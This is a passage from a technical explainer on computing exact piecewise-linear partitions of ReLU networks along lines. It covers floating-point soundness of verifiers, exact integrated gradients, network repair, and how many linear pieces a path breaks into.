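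We can apply this to the loan example by dividing the ten years at α = 1/2. In the earlier half, the score's neuron runs from −1 to 0.5, so it crosses zero 2/3 of the way through that half, at α = 1/3. In the later half, the premium's neuron runs from 1 to −2, so it crosses zero 1/3 of the way through, at α = 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3. The second layer's input then runs from −0.5 at α = 1/2 to 1 at α = 2/3, so it crosses zero 1/3 of the way between them, at α = 1/2 + 1/18 = 5/9. These are the same cuts as before, plus an unnecessary point at α = 1/2 where the halves meet.

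Working in sections saves memory but not time, since the program still has to find every cut. However, the sections are independent, so several machines could process them in parallel.

Memory is a practical limit for generators too. Mirman and colleagues wrote their own GPU version of the exact method, and it often ran out of memory on a 12 GB card. They counted each such failure as an uninformative result. Processing the path in sections might have avoided some of these failures, if it finished within the 60 seconds they allowed per path.

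### Is the algorithm too obvious?

The hardest step in the algorithm is solving a linear equation in one unknown. This simplicity was the main concern of one of the three NeurIPS reviewers of Sotoudeh and Thakur's paper. The reviewer saw ExactLine as repeated use of the most straightforward way to find the pieces, and found it hard to believe that nobody had done something similar before. The other two reviewers were more positive. One called the algorithm an important new contribution, and the other found the idea novel but its applications limited.

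The objection seems fair as a comment on the algorithm itself. Sotoudeh and Thakur themselves cite earlier work that also considered one-dimensional inputs, though they note that it paid little attention to the algorithm behind its experiments.

The better argument for ExactLine is that it identified a problem where the obvious method, enumerating the combinations of neuron signs, works. A layer with 100 ReLU neurons has 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations, too many to enumerate, but a straight line entering the layer meets at most 101 of them because each neuron changes sign at most once along the line.

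*SyReNN* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) extends the method to two dimensions with a tool that partitions flat regions of the input space as well as lines. Each piece of a region is a polygon, which the tool stores as a list of corners. If a neuron's input is positive at some corners and negative at others, the tool splits the polygon along the line where the input is zero. It finds the two points where this line meets the polygon's boundary by applying the crossing-ratio formula to the edge containing each point. The worst-case running time is exponential, but Sotoudeh and Thakur didn't encounter this in practice.

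### Rounding errors

The partition is exact only in real arithmetic. Computers normally use floating-point numbers, which keep only about 7 significant digits in single precision and 16 in double precision. Neither can exactly store the cut at 1/3 in the loan example. The nearest single-precision number is about 0.33333334.

Small errors in the computed values usually put a cut slightly out of place. If Qᵢ and Rᵢ may each be off by up to δ, the crossing ratio may be off by about δ/|Rᵢ − Qᵢ|. In the loan example, the score's neuron goes from −1 to 2, so an error of 10⁻⁶ would shift its cut by at most about 3 × 10⁻⁷ of the line.

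If a neuron's input went only from −10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁶, the same error could shift the cut by a third of the piece or make the program miss it. But the input is close to zero along the whole piece, so the neuron's output is nearly right wherever the program places the cut. The greater risk is that later layers multiply the small error in that output by large weights.

Sotoudeh and Thakur acknowledge that their program uses floating-point arithmetic throughout. They say the errors are small in practice and unlikely to cause meaningful problems, but they give no measurements. They also argue that a misplaced cut is easier to interpret than the errors in Reluplex, an earlier verifier based on the simplex method for linear programming, where rounding disturbs the solver's intermediate steps.

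Mirman and colleagues describe their probability bounds as guaranteed to be correct 100% of the time, but they also say their exact results match ExactLine's only "up to floating point". The guarantee therefore holds for the method in real arithmetic. Rounding error could matter for their narrowest bounds, some of which are less than 3 × 10⁻⁶ wide. In single precision, the default in the software library they used, a width of 3 × 10⁻⁶ is only about 50 times the gap between neighbouring numbers just below 1.

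### Certificates that rounding invalidates

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding can make a certificate false. They studied MIPVerify, a verifier that is supposed to settle every case exactly. It certified that no small change to an image, within a fixed limit per pixel, would change a classifier's answer. Jia and Rinard then looked for counterexamples in three steps:

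1. They darkened an image until MIPVerify could only just certify it.
2. Among the permitted changes to this image, they found one that left the classifier's answer almost tied.
3. They added random changes of up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ per pixel until the running program gave a different answer.

They tried this on 32 images from each of two datasets, with five standard implementations of convolution, and found a counterexample in 82 of the 320 cases. The fastest implementation, which also has larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82.

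Jia and Rinard deliberately searched for images at the edge of what the verifier would certify, so these figures don't measure how often ordinary certificates are wrong. But exact methods are especially vulnerable to rounding errors at that edge. CROWN, a verifier with looser bounds, certified 29 of the 32 original images in one dataset and none of the darkened versions, because the looseness of its bounds happened to offset the rounding errors.

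To check whether rounding could matter on a latent path, we can compare the detector's smallest absolute score with the rounding error. The score is affine on each piece, so if it keeps its sign along the path, it comes closest to zero at a cut or an endpoint. If the smallest absolute score is 0.3 and rounding errors are around 10⁻⁵, rounding is unlikely to have changed the answer. If the smallest absolute score is 10⁻⁶, the certificate is doubtful.

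Jia and Rinard warn that a safety margin like this is not a proof. They built a network for which even CROWN gave a wrong result, and they point out that someone who controls the network can rescale its scores to make a tiny margin look large.

### What outward rounding would repair

The standard fix for interval arithmetic is outward rounding, which rounds each lower bound down and each upper bound up. *No Soundness in the Real World* proves that, for sums, the resulting interval always contains the true real value. Jia and Rinard note that some verifiers with looser bounds already round this way.

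ExactLine could do the same by storing a narrow interval in place of each number. Suppose we know the inputs of the score's neuron at Q and R only to within 10⁻⁶. Its cut then lies between (1 − 10⁻⁶)/3 and (1 + 10⁻⁶)/3. The neuron is certainly inactive before this gap and certainly active after it. Within the gap it could be either, but a very small box contains all its possible outputs. The partition becomes a list of pieces separated by tiny boxes, and a certificate based on it would be sound for the network as a function on real numbers.

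However, intervals tend to widen from layer to layer because interval arithmetic ignores how values vary together. An interval that started 10⁻⁷ wide and grew tenfold at each of eight layers would end up 10 wide, too wide to prove anything. With the same growth, an interval that started 10⁻¹⁶ wide, roughly what double precision allows, would end up 10⁻⁸ wide.

A program could also avoid rounding by computing with exact fractions, as we did to get 5/9. This is possible because ExactLine needs only comparisons and the four basic operations of arithmetic, and floating-point weights are fractions. But the numerators and denominators would get longer at every layer. Jia and Rinard consider exact arithmetic unlikely to be fast enough for the verifiers they discuss.

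Neither repair covers the network as it runs in floating-point arithmetic, where the result of a sum depends on the order of its terms. For example, in single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, but 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1. Different hardware and software add the terms in different orders. *No Soundness in the Real World* proves that if every order is possible, an outward-rounded interval computed in one order can fail to contain the result computed in another.

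The same paper turns this into an attack by hiding in a digit classifier a neuron that computes such a sum. One version was 98.11% accurate in double precision and 0.11% in single precision, and none of the verifiers tested reliably detected this kind of manipulation. Interval bounds do cover the running program's output if the program always adds in the same order and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding.

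When a program computes the code e₁ + α(e₂ − e₁), it rounds each of the 32 or 64 coordinates, so the result usually lies slightly off the line and a proof about the line doesn't cover it. A certificate for a box or a ball does cover such rounded codes, except near the region's boundary.

Verifying the program itself, including its rounding, is possible but still difficult. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports results for eight software verifiers on 912 neural-network cases. CBMC gave the most correct answers, 375 in its best configuration, but also raised 69 false alarms. ESBMC made no mistakes in the same configuration but settled only 131 cases.

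Other researchers are designing verifiers to account for rounding errors. *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* reports preliminary evidence of unsound results in several leading verifiers and proposes JET, a solver for graphics processors that accounts for rounding. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the problem for certificates based on a limit to how fast a network's output can change.

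## Reading answers off an exact partition

The list of cuts and the network's output at each one let us answer many questions about the whole line with a little arithmetic.

### Checking a property on each piece

A property is linear if it requires a weighted sum of the outputs to stay on one side of a fixed number. Two examples are "the detector's score for 'bald' is negative" and "the approval score exceeds the premium", which means y₁ − y₂ > 0. On a single piece the sum changes at a constant rate, so its largest and smallest values are at the ends. If the property holds at both ends, it holds on the whole piece, and likewise if it fails at both. If it holds at only one end, it changes once in between, at the position given by the crossing-ratio formula.

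In the loan example, the property fails at both ends of the first piece and holds at both ends of the last. On the middle piece, it switches from failing to holding at 5/9, the cut we found when we added a second layer. The approval score therefore exceeds the premium from 5/9 onward, on exactly 4/9 of the path.

Some properties combine several linear conditions. For a classifier with ten classes, for example, we check nine score differences at each end of a piece. Sotoudeh and Thakur do the same in two dimensions, checking the corners of each polygon.

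The check doesn't work for a property of the form "the answer is A or B". Suppose that on one piece A's score falls from 2 to 0, B's rises from 0 to 2 and C's stays at 1.5. A wins at one end and B at the other, but C wins on the middle half of the piece. For such a property we have to find every point where the winner changes.

### Lines through a collision-avoidance network

The ACAS Xu network takes five numbers that describe an encounter with another aircraft and selects one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, strong left, weak right or strong right. Sotoudeh and Thakur partitioned lines through its input space and marked which advisory the network gives on each stretch.

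One of these was the line of head-on encounters that had "strong left" advice inside a "weak left" region. Only the distance to the intruder varies along it. On other lines, the intruder's direction varies and its distance stays fixed. Such a line is straight in the network's input space, but the intruder's positions along it form an arc around the aircraft in the sky.

Drawing many lines of both kinds on one plot gave a grid around the aircraft. The grid showed several regions of strong turns where the network otherwise advises weak ones, and a sizeable region behind the aircraft where an intruder on the left can trigger a weak left turn, towards the intruder. A plot made from samples looked mostly symmetric and missed most of this.

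The exact partition covers every point on the grid's lines, but a small region between the lines could still go unnoticed.

Sotoudeh and Thakur later closed those gaps with their two-dimensional tool. They fixed both aircraft's speeds and the intruder's heading, and mapped the advisory for every position of the intruder. Eight such maps each had 30,000 to 39,000 pieces and took 10 to 13 seconds to compute on 16 processor cores. For comparison, they ran DeepPoly, a verifier that uses convex relaxation, on the same maps. With each map divided into 625 parts, DeepPoly took 8 to 10 seconds and could not classify most of the interesting region. With 10,000 parts, it took over two minutes and its boundaries were still imprecise.

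### Exact integrated gradients

The partition also gives the network's slope at every point of the line, which a method called integrated gradients needs. The method divides a change in a network's output among its inputs, for example among the pixels of an image. It compares the input x with a baseline x′, often a black image, and follows the straight line between them. The attribution to input i is

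IG_i(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα,

which is the change in that input multiplied by the average sensitivity of the output F to it along the line. By the chain rule, the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

In a ReLU network, no neuron's input changes sign between two neighbouring cuts, so the gradient is constant on each piece. The integral becomes a finite sum over the pieces, where each term is the gradient at the piece's midpoint multiplied by the change in the input across the piece.

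For the loan example, let F = y₁ − y₂, without the added ReLU, and let the applicant at age 20 be the baseline. Only the premium's neuron is active on the first piece, so F = −(2.0 × age − 1.3 × income + 3) and the gradient is (−2, 1.3). Both neurons are active on the second piece, and only the score's neuron is active on the third. Each piece covers 10/3 years of age and 20/3 thousand dollars of income.

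| Piece | Gradient (age, income) | Due to age | Due to income | Change in F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | (−2, 1.3) | −6.67 | 8.67 | 2 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | (−3.7, 2.3) | −12.33 | 15.33 | 3 |
| 2/3 to 1 | (−1.7, 1) | −5.67 | 6.67 | 1 |
| Whole path | | −24.67 | 30.67 | 6 |

Getting older lowers F by 24.67 and earning more raises it by 30.67. The net change is 6, which matches the rise in F from −4 to 2.

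This calculation needs cuts that other questions don't. For example, F(a, b) = ReLU(a) − ReLU(−b) equals a along the line from (−1, −1) to (1, 1), so the shortest exact partition is a single piece. But the gradient is (0, 1) on the first half and (1, 0) on the second, so each input should get an attribution of 1. A program that removed the middle cut and took the gradient at (0.5, 0.5) would attribute the whole change of 2 to a. Sotoudeh and Thakur point out that their definition fixes only the slope along the line. Their algorithm still avoids this error because it cuts wherever any neuron changes sign.

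### How wrong the sampled attributions were

Before ExactLine, software approximated the integral from samples. The usual method was a left sum, which averages the gradients at m evenly spaced points, starting at the baseline. Users were advised to take enough samples for the attributions to add up to roughly the change in the output, in practice between 20 and 1,000.

Sotoudeh and Thakur tested this advice on three convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. For every test image, they computed the exact attributions against a black baseline and compared them with a left sum that used the recommended number of samples. The left sum's mean relative error was 24.95% for the small network, 24.05% for the medium one and 45.34% for the big one.

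In the loan example, a sampled result passes the recommended check but is still wrong. The table below divides the line into four equal intervals. A right sum uses the gradient at the far end of each interval instead of the near end, and the trapezoidal rule averages the two.

| Method | Age | Income | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | −24.67 | 30.67 | 6 |
| Left sum | −23.5 | 29.5 | 6 |
| Right sum | −22.75 | 28 | 5.25 |
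| Trapezoidal rule | −23.125 | 28.75 | 5.625 |

The left sum gives exactly the right total even though both attributions are off by 1.17, because the two errors cancel when we add the attributions. An image has thousands of inputs, so errors can cancel in many more ways.

But a large relative error doesn't necessarily change which pixels look important, so the error figures don't show whether exact attributions produce better saliency maps, the pictures that highlight influential pixels. One of Sotoudeh and Thakur's reviewers wanted experiments to test this.

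In a second experiment, Sotoudeh and Thakur increased the number of samples until the result came within 5% of the exact one. Sometimes five samples gave a very accurate result by luck, while four or six gave a very poor one, so they also required the error to stay below 5% with up to five more samples. The table gives the average number of samples needed.

| Network | Left sum | Right sum | Trapezoidal rule |
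|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 136.74 | 139.40 | 91.67 |
| Medium | 150.31 | 147.59 | 91.57 |
| Big | 269.43 | 278.20 | 222.79 |

The trapezoidal rule needed 33%, 39% and 17% fewer samples than the left sum. These averages exclude outliers that needed more than 1,000 samples, so they understate how many samples the hardest images need. A reviewer asked about the variance, which matters when choosing one sample count for all images.

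Exact attributions require one gradient per piece, or about 14,000 gradients on average for the big network. Sotoudeh and Thakur recommend computing them for small networks, where this takes a few seconds at most. For larger networks, they suggest using exact results on a test set to find out how many samples are enough, then sampling after that.

Sotoudeh and Thakur say that these results led to the trapezoidal rule being adopted in the official implementation of integrated gradients. DEEL's *Integrated Gradients*, part of another attribution library, also uses it. Captum's *Integrated Gradients*, for PyTorch, defaults to Gauss–Legendre quadrature with 50 steps, which spaces its samples unevenly.

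### When the trapezoidal rule loses

The trapezoidal rule isn't always better than left and right sums. In the loan example with four intervals, it is off by 1.54 for age and 1.92 for income, while the left sum is off by 1.17 for each. A reviewer had asked whether the trapezoidal rule is always better, which would have meant the finding was nothing new.

The standard error bound for the trapezoidal rule doesn't apply to the gradient of a ReLU network, which jumps at the cuts and so has no second derivative there. *IGU-LoRA* (2026) gives this bound as C₂/(12N²) for N intervals, where C₂ is a bound on the second derivative of the integrand. Doubling N divides the error bound by four, so the reviewer's expectation is reasonable for smooth functions.

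Suppose the gradient jumps once, by J, between two samples that are 1/N apart. The left sum uses the old gradient for the whole interval, so its error can approach J/N. The trapezoidal rule uses each gradient for half the interval, so its error is at most J/(2N). The left sum is still more accurate if the jump falls in the last quarter of the interval, and the right sum is if it falls in the first quarter.

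Sotoudeh and Thakur report that every network they tested had images on which the trapezoidal rule was less accurate than both left and right sums. If all three used the same intervals, the trapezoidal rule couldn't be worse than both, because it is their average. Presumably they used the same number of samples for each method, so the trapezoidal rule had one fewer interval.

Exact attribution has become harder to apply since 2019. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes smooth activations as the norm in modern architectures, and networks that use them don't have piecewise constant gradients. Some newer attribution methods also integrate along curved paths, which ExactLine can't partition. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) describes two of them, BlurIG and GIG.

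### Repairing a network along lines

An exact partition can also help correct a network. In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Sotoudeh and Thakur started from an 88,010-parameter classifier of handwritten digits. It correctly classified 96.5% of clean test images but only 19.5% of the same images with artificial fog. They drew lines from clean images to their foggy versions, with each point on a line showing the digit under a different amount of fog. They required the repaired network to assign the clean image's class to every point on each line.

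The obstacle is that changing a weight normally changes the affine maps and also moves the cuts, so a partition of the old network is no use for the new one. Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid this by keeping two copies of the weights. The original copy determines which neurons are active, and the other copy computes the values. They change only one layer of the copy that computes the values, which has two consequences:

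- The cuts stay where they were, so it is enough to require the right class at the ends of each piece.
- The output at any fixed input is an affine function of the weight changes, so each requirement becomes a linear inequality.

A linear programming solver then finds the smallest change to that layer that satisfies every inequality, or proves that none exists. The repaired network's output may jump at a cut, so each cut needs checking twice, once for the piece on each side.

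For 100 lines this gave 16,024 points to check, or about 80 pieces per line. Finding the pieces took one second. Sotoudeh and Thakur compared the repairs with fine-tuning (further training) on the same number of random points from the lines. The table shows the results on 10,000 foggy test images and their clean versions.

| Method | Accuracy on foggy images | Loss on clean images (points) | Time |
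|---|---|---|---|
| Repair of the last layer | 65.5% | 5.9 | 18.4 s |
| Repair of the layer before it | 62.4% | 2.4 | 10 min 56 s |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.01 | 79.5% | 3.2 | 1.6 s |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.05 | 57.2% | 31.4 | 3.1 s |

With the better learning rate, fine-tuning was faster than either repair and more accurate on foggy images. It also lost less accuracy on clean images than the repair of the last layer. With the other rate it did much worse, and on a smaller set of 50 lines that rate left the network's accuracy close to chance. The repair doesn't need a learning rate, and it comes with a proof for every point on the 100 lines, which fine-tuning can't give. The proof doesn't extend to other foggy images, and the repaired network still gets about a third of those wrong.

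Sotoudeh and Thakur used the same technique in two dimensions to remove the unwanted strong turns from the ACAS Xu network, along with the weak left turns towards an intruder behind the aircraft.

The fog experiment uses straight lines in pixel space, but the method would also work on a latent path, where the repair can change a single layer of the detector and leave the generator unchanged. If the detector's output were "bald" for part of a head's turn, the solver could look for the smallest change to that layer that makes the output "not bald" along the entire path.

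## How many pieces a path breaks into

The exact method has to carry every cut through all the remaining layers, so its running time is roughly the number of cuts multiplied by the time the network needs for one image. A path with 10,000 pieces takes about as long as running the network on 10,000 images, which is quick. A path with a trillion pieces would take too long to analyze, and nothing in the algorithm prevents a path from breaking into that many.

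### The worst case

Suppose a path has k pieces when it enters a ReLU layer with d neurons. Each neuron cuts a piece at most once, so the layer divides each piece into at most d + 1 parts, and the path leaves with at most k(d + 1) pieces. Since it starts as a single piece, l layers of d neurons produce at most

(d + 1)ˡ

pieces. If the layers have different widths, the bound is the product of each width plus one. By the same reasoning, a max-pooling layer with w windows of s entries multiplies the count by at most w(s − 1) + 1.

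For a fixed number of layers, the bound is polynomial in the width. Doubling the width of a five-layer network raises it about 32-fold. The bound is exponential in the depth, so doubling the number of layers squares it. It therefore depends far more on how the neurons are arranged than on how many there are, as we can see by distributing 60 neurons in different ways.

| Arrangement | Maximum number of pieces |
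|---|---|
| 1 layer of 60 | 61 |
| 2 layers of 30 | 961 |
| 3 layers of 20 | 9,261 |
| 6 layers of 10 | 1,771,561 |
| 20 layers of 3 | about 1.1 trillion |

Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017) proved in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* that some choice of weights reaches this maximum whenever each layer has at least three neurons. A tighter bound therefore has to assume something about the weights.

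### The tent map

Two neurons per layer are already enough for exponential growth. Consider the function

T(x) = 2ReLU(x) − 4ReLU(x − 1/2).

The tent map rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1/2, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, used it to show that some functions that a deep network computes with few neurons require exponentially many in a shallow one.

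Suppose a second copy of T takes the output of the first as its input. As x goes from 0 to 1/2, the second copy's input goes from 0 to 1, so its output rises and falls once. Its output rises and falls again as x goes from 1/2 to 1. The graph of T(T(x)) therefore has two tents made of four straight pieces, with breaks at 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4.

Each further copy doubles the number of pieces. Every existing piece runs between 0 and 1, so it crosses 1/2 exactly once. The input to the next copy's neuron ReLU(x − 1/2) changes sign at that point, which splits the piece in half. In that copy's output, both halves again run between 0 and 1, so the following copy splits each of them the same way. After l copies there are 2ˡ pieces, with slopes of 2ˡ and −2ˡ. Thirty copies contain 60 neurons and produce over a billion pieces.

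This construction needs precise weights. When Hanin and Rolnick (2019) added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases of a similar network in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, most of its pieces disappeared.

If we lower the tent by multiplying T by at most 1/2, its output never exceeds 1/2, so the second neuron of the next copy never becomes active. Chaining any number of these copies therefore gives a single shrunken tent with two pieces. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) uses this example to argue that the advantage of depth disappears if we measure a network by a norm (roughly, the size of its weights) instead of its number of neurons.

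### The average over random weights

Hanin and Rolnick calculated how many pieces to expect on a line when the weights and biases are random, as they are before training. The expected number grows in proportion to the number of neurons and does not grow exponentially with depth.

Let z(x) be the weighted sum of one neuron's inputs at position x on the line. The neuron switches wherever z(x) equals a threshold b, which is the negative of the neuron's bias. Suppose the rises and falls of z along the line add up to 2, and b is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of width 4 that contains all the values of z. The expected number of switches is then 2/4 = 0.5.

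It makes no difference whether z covers that distance in one sweep or in a thousand small wiggles. In the second case, z can hit the same threshold a thousand times, but a random threshold rarely falls within the narrow band that the wiggles cover. In general, a neuron's expected number of switches is

∫ E[|z′(x)| ρ(z(x))] dx,

where ρ is the probability density of b. Hanin and Rolnick's theorem adds up these integrals over all neurons, counting only the switches that affect the network's output.

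The sum stays proportional to the number of neurons as long as the slopes z′ don't grow with depth. In the tent construction, the slopes double at every layer, which produces exponentially many pieces.

The theorem covers fully connected networks and makes two assumptions:

- Given all the other weights and biases, any group of biases has a probability density. This rules out biases that are fixed or exactly equal to each other.
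- The weights also have a joint probability density.

To turn the formula into a bound, Hanin and Rolnick also assume that the weights and biases are independent, that the average slope never exceeds a constant C_grad, and that the density of a bias never exceeds C_bias. The expected number of cuts per unit length is then at most 2 × C_grad × C_bias × (number of neurons).

With a standard initialization, C_grad has the form Ce^(C(1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + …)), where n₁, n₂, … are the layer widths and C doesn't depend on the architecture. The sum in the exponent is 0.005 for five layers of 1,000 neurons but 25 for 50 layers of two neurons, so the bound still allows exponential growth in deep, narrow networks like a chain of tents.

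Image generators don't fit these assumptions exactly. Neurons in the same channel of a convolutional layer share their weights and usually their bias, so one neuron's bias determines another's. Hanin and Rolnick say their upper bounds extend to other patterns of connections but don't give details.

The result is also only an average, and the paper leaves the variance for later work. The average still limits the exceptions somewhat, since at most 1% of random networks can have more than 100 times the mean number of pieces.

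### Counts on trained networks

Training could in principle move a network towards the worst case. Hanin and Rolnick tested this on fully connected networks that classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset with 95–98% accuracy. In each of six runs, they drew 100 lines, each through the origin and a random training image, and counted exactly how many pieces each line broke into.

Before training, the networks had about one piece per neuron. The count fell slightly early in training and then rose again, but it stayed within a small constant factor of the number of neurons. The theoretical bound is much looser for these networks. Their biases had a standard deviation of 0.001, so the probability density of the biases peaked at about 400, and the bound allows hundreds of cuts per neuron per unit of length.

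For convolutional networks, Sotoudeh and Thakur give counts from their integrated gradients experiment on CIFAR-10, where each line starts at a black image.

| Network | Average number of pieces |
|---|---|
| Small | 2,583 |
| Medium | 3,579 |
| Big | 14,065 |

Sotoudeh and Thakur mention that ExactLine often takes only seconds on networks with over 60,000 neurons. If the big network is one of these, an average line has fewer than one piece for every four neurons. Barring ties, each cut comes from one neuron changing sign, so about 14,000 cuts can involve at most about that many neurons. The other three quarters or more never change sign on an average line. This agrees with Sotoudeh and Thakur's remark that most ReLUs were "stable".

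The input to a first-layer neuron changes sign along the line only if it has opposite signs at the two ends, which is unlikely when the ends are similar. If its values at the two ends are jointly Gaussian with mean zero and correlation r, they have opposite signs with probability arccos(r)/π, which is 50% for r = 0, 14% for r = 0.9 and 4.5% for r = 0.99. The probability is lower still if the neuron's input is usually far below zero. Neurons in later layers can switch several times, but only where their input crosses zero.

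The linear growth is special to lines. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), a survey, summarizes later work by Hanin and Rolnick on input regions with n dimensions. For a network with N neurons, the expected number of pieces in such a region is at most of the order of Nⁿ/n!, apart from a constant that depends on the network. Without that constant, the bound for 20,000 neurons is 20,000 pieces on a line, 200 million on a plane and over a trillion in three dimensions.

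### Do better generators produce more pieces?

Mirman and colleagues claim that the number of pieces is a greater problem for generators than for classifiers, and that better generators break a path into more pieces. They suggest thinking of this number as a model's "generative resolution".

Along a single piece, the images are only a cross-fade between the two end images. If the path of a turning head had only three pieces, the generator would produce three cross-fades, each with double exposures. To move the edge of a nose smoothly across the picture, a generator needs many short pieces, so that the two images at the ends of each piece are nearly the same.

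This shows that a good generator needs many pieces, but it doesn't show that having many is enough. A randomly initialized network already has about one piece per neuron if it behaves like Hanin and Rolnick's classifiers. In their experiment, accuracy rose to over 95% during training while the number of pieces hardly changed.

Mirman and colleagues don't report how many pieces the paths break into. Their evidence is indirect, since they report that exact analysis often ran out of memory on CelebA paths but not on MNIST paths. However, the networks also differed in size, and we can estimate whether that alone would explain the difference.

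According to the layer sizes in the paper's appendix, the MNIST generator has 14,512 neurons, including 12,544 in its widest layer. If the path breaks into one piece per neuron and each number takes four bytes, storing that layer's values at every cut between pieces takes about 0.7 gigabytes, which fits easily on a 12-gigabyte card. The CelebA generator has 74,128 neurons, including roughly 60,000 or more in its widest layer, so the same calculation gives over 17 gigabytes. We would therefore expect the failures on CelebA even if the generator's quality had no effect on the number of pieces per neuron.

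The MNIST runs also give a rough upper limit on the actual number of pieces. If the program kept all the cuts in memory at once, at most about 240,000 could fit at the widest layer. The worst-case bound for the generator and detector together is much higher, at about 4 × 10¹⁶ pieces.

One of their timings even suggests the opposite. They called CycleAE with 64 latent dimensions the most successful of the four generators they compared on a turning head, and its analysis was also the fastest, at 30 seconds. This is weak evidence, since ApproxLine had replaced many of the pieces with boxes. A direct test would count the pieces on one path at several stages of a generator's training, which keeps the architecture fixed while the images improve.

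### More pieces towards adversarial images

An adversarial example is an image with a small change, often invisible to people, that makes a classifier give a wrong answer. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) creates one by raising or lowering each pixel by the same small amount, in whichever direction should increase the classifier's error according to the gradient at the original image.

Sotoudeh and Thakur used ExactLine to compare two lines from an image, one to its FGSM version and one to a randomly changed version at the same distance. They computed each line's density, which is the number of pieces divided by the line's length. They did this for networks trained normally, with PGD (which uses adversarial examples as training images), and with DiffAI (which optimizes bounds that a verifier computes over all small changes to an image).

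The table shows the density towards the FGSM image divided by the density in the random direction. The ranges in brackets run from the 25th to the 75th percentile.

| Training | MNIST, median | CIFAR-10, median |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.36 (0.99–1.76) | 1.78 (1.60–2.02) |
| DiffAI | 0.98 (0.92–1.38) | 1.67 (1.47–2.03) |
| PGD | 1.22 (0.97–1.51) | 1.84 (1.65–2.10) |

On CIFAR-10, the adversarial direction clearly has more pieces with every kind of training. The effect is weaker on MNIST, where at least a quarter of the lines show no increase, and with DiffAI the median does not increase either.

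Sotoudeh and Thakur also divided the density in the normally trained network by the density in each robustly trained one. A ratio above 1 means that robust training reduced the number of pieces.

| Dataset and direction | Normal / DiffAI, median | Normal / PGD, median |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FGSM | 3.05 (2.05–4.11) | 0.88 (0.66–1.14) |
| MNIST, random | 2.50 (1.67–3.00) | 0.80 (0.62–1.00) |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 3.37 (2.77–4.94) | 1.48 (1.22–1.67) |
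| CIFAR-10, random | 3.43 (2.78–4.42) | 1.51 (1.21–1.80) |

They summarize this as up to five times fewer pieces in robustly trained networks. That figure matches the 75th percentile for DiffAI on CIFAR-10, while the medians for DiffAI give factors between 2.5 and 3.4. They also count PGD among the methods that make networks more linear, but their MNIST figures contradict this, since the typical PGD network had about 14% more pieces than the normal one in the FGSM direction and 25% more in the random direction.

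Sotoudeh and Thakur leave open whether fewer pieces cause robustness, robustness causes fewer pieces, or something else causes both. For DiffAI, the training method is a plausible explanation. A verifier's bounds get looser at neurons that might switch, so training that rewards tight bounds also rewards neurons that keep their sign. Whatever the cause, a detector trained this way should take less computation to analyze exactly, although the generator would still contribute as many pieces as before.

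### Does this refute the linear explanation?

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2015 that adversarial examples exist because networks are too linear. Many tiny input changes, each in the right direction, can add up to a large change in the output without any sharp bend in the function. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, and every weight is 0.01 or −0.01. Changing each number by 0.03 in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by 3,072 × 0.03 × 0.01 = 0.92. If the signs of the changes are random, most contributions cancel and the score typically changes by only about 0.017.

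Sotoudeh and Thakur read this explanation as assuming that an image and its adversarial version lie on the same piece. In their experiment, the lines between such pairs crossed many pieces, which refutes that assumption.

However, a function with many pieces can still be nearly straight. If its slope alternates between 1.00 and 1.01 over a thousand pieces, a single straight line describes it almost perfectly. The linear explanation requires only that the function be nearly straight between the two images.

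The higher density in the FGSM direction is also weaker evidence than it seems. Under Hanin and Rolnick's formula, the expected number of switches is higher when the neurons' inputs change faster along the line. FGSM chooses a direction in which the score changes quickly, and many neurons' inputs probably change quickly in that direction too. In the example above, the score changes about 55 times as much in the FGSM direction as in a random one, so a 1.8-fold increase in pieces would be small by comparison.

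Sotoudeh and Thakur recognized that the same-piece assumption was stronger than necessary, so they also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradient on every piece along the line. They averaged the relative error, giving longer pieces more weight. An error near zero would have meant that the pieces all had about the same slope. Over all the images, the average difference was more than 250% of the size of the original gradient.

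This is much better evidence than the piece count, but it still doesn't settle the question, because a gradient covers every direction in the input space and the linear explanation concerns only one. For example, let

F(x, y) = x + 2.5 ReLU(0.1x + y − 0.1)

and move along the line y = 0. The neuron switches on at x = 1, and the gradient changes from (1, 0) to (1.25, 2.5). That is a relative error of 251%, but the slope along the line only rises from 1 to 1.25. At x = 2, the tangent from the starting point predicts a value of 2, and the true value is 2.25.

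A few images can also dominate an average of relative errors. When a classifier's gradient at the original image is close to zero, even a modest gradient further along the line produces a very large relative error. Sotoudeh and Thakur don't report a median for this measurement.

A more direct test would compare the change in score that the tangent predicts with the actual change. This needs only one gradient and two runs of the network per image. ExactLine could then show where along the line the predicted and actual scores diverge.

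## Replacing pieces with boxes

When a path breaks into more pieces than memory can hold, ApproxLine encloses some of the pieces in boxes, which loses some precision. A box takes up little memory, and later layers never split it.

### Why one convex set is too coarse

A single convex set around the whole path, such as a zonotope, would be simpler but would also contain the pixel-wise average of the two end images, where the detector may be wrong. Mirman and colleagues point out that a tighter relaxation doesn't help, because even the path's convex hull, the smallest convex set around it, contains this average.

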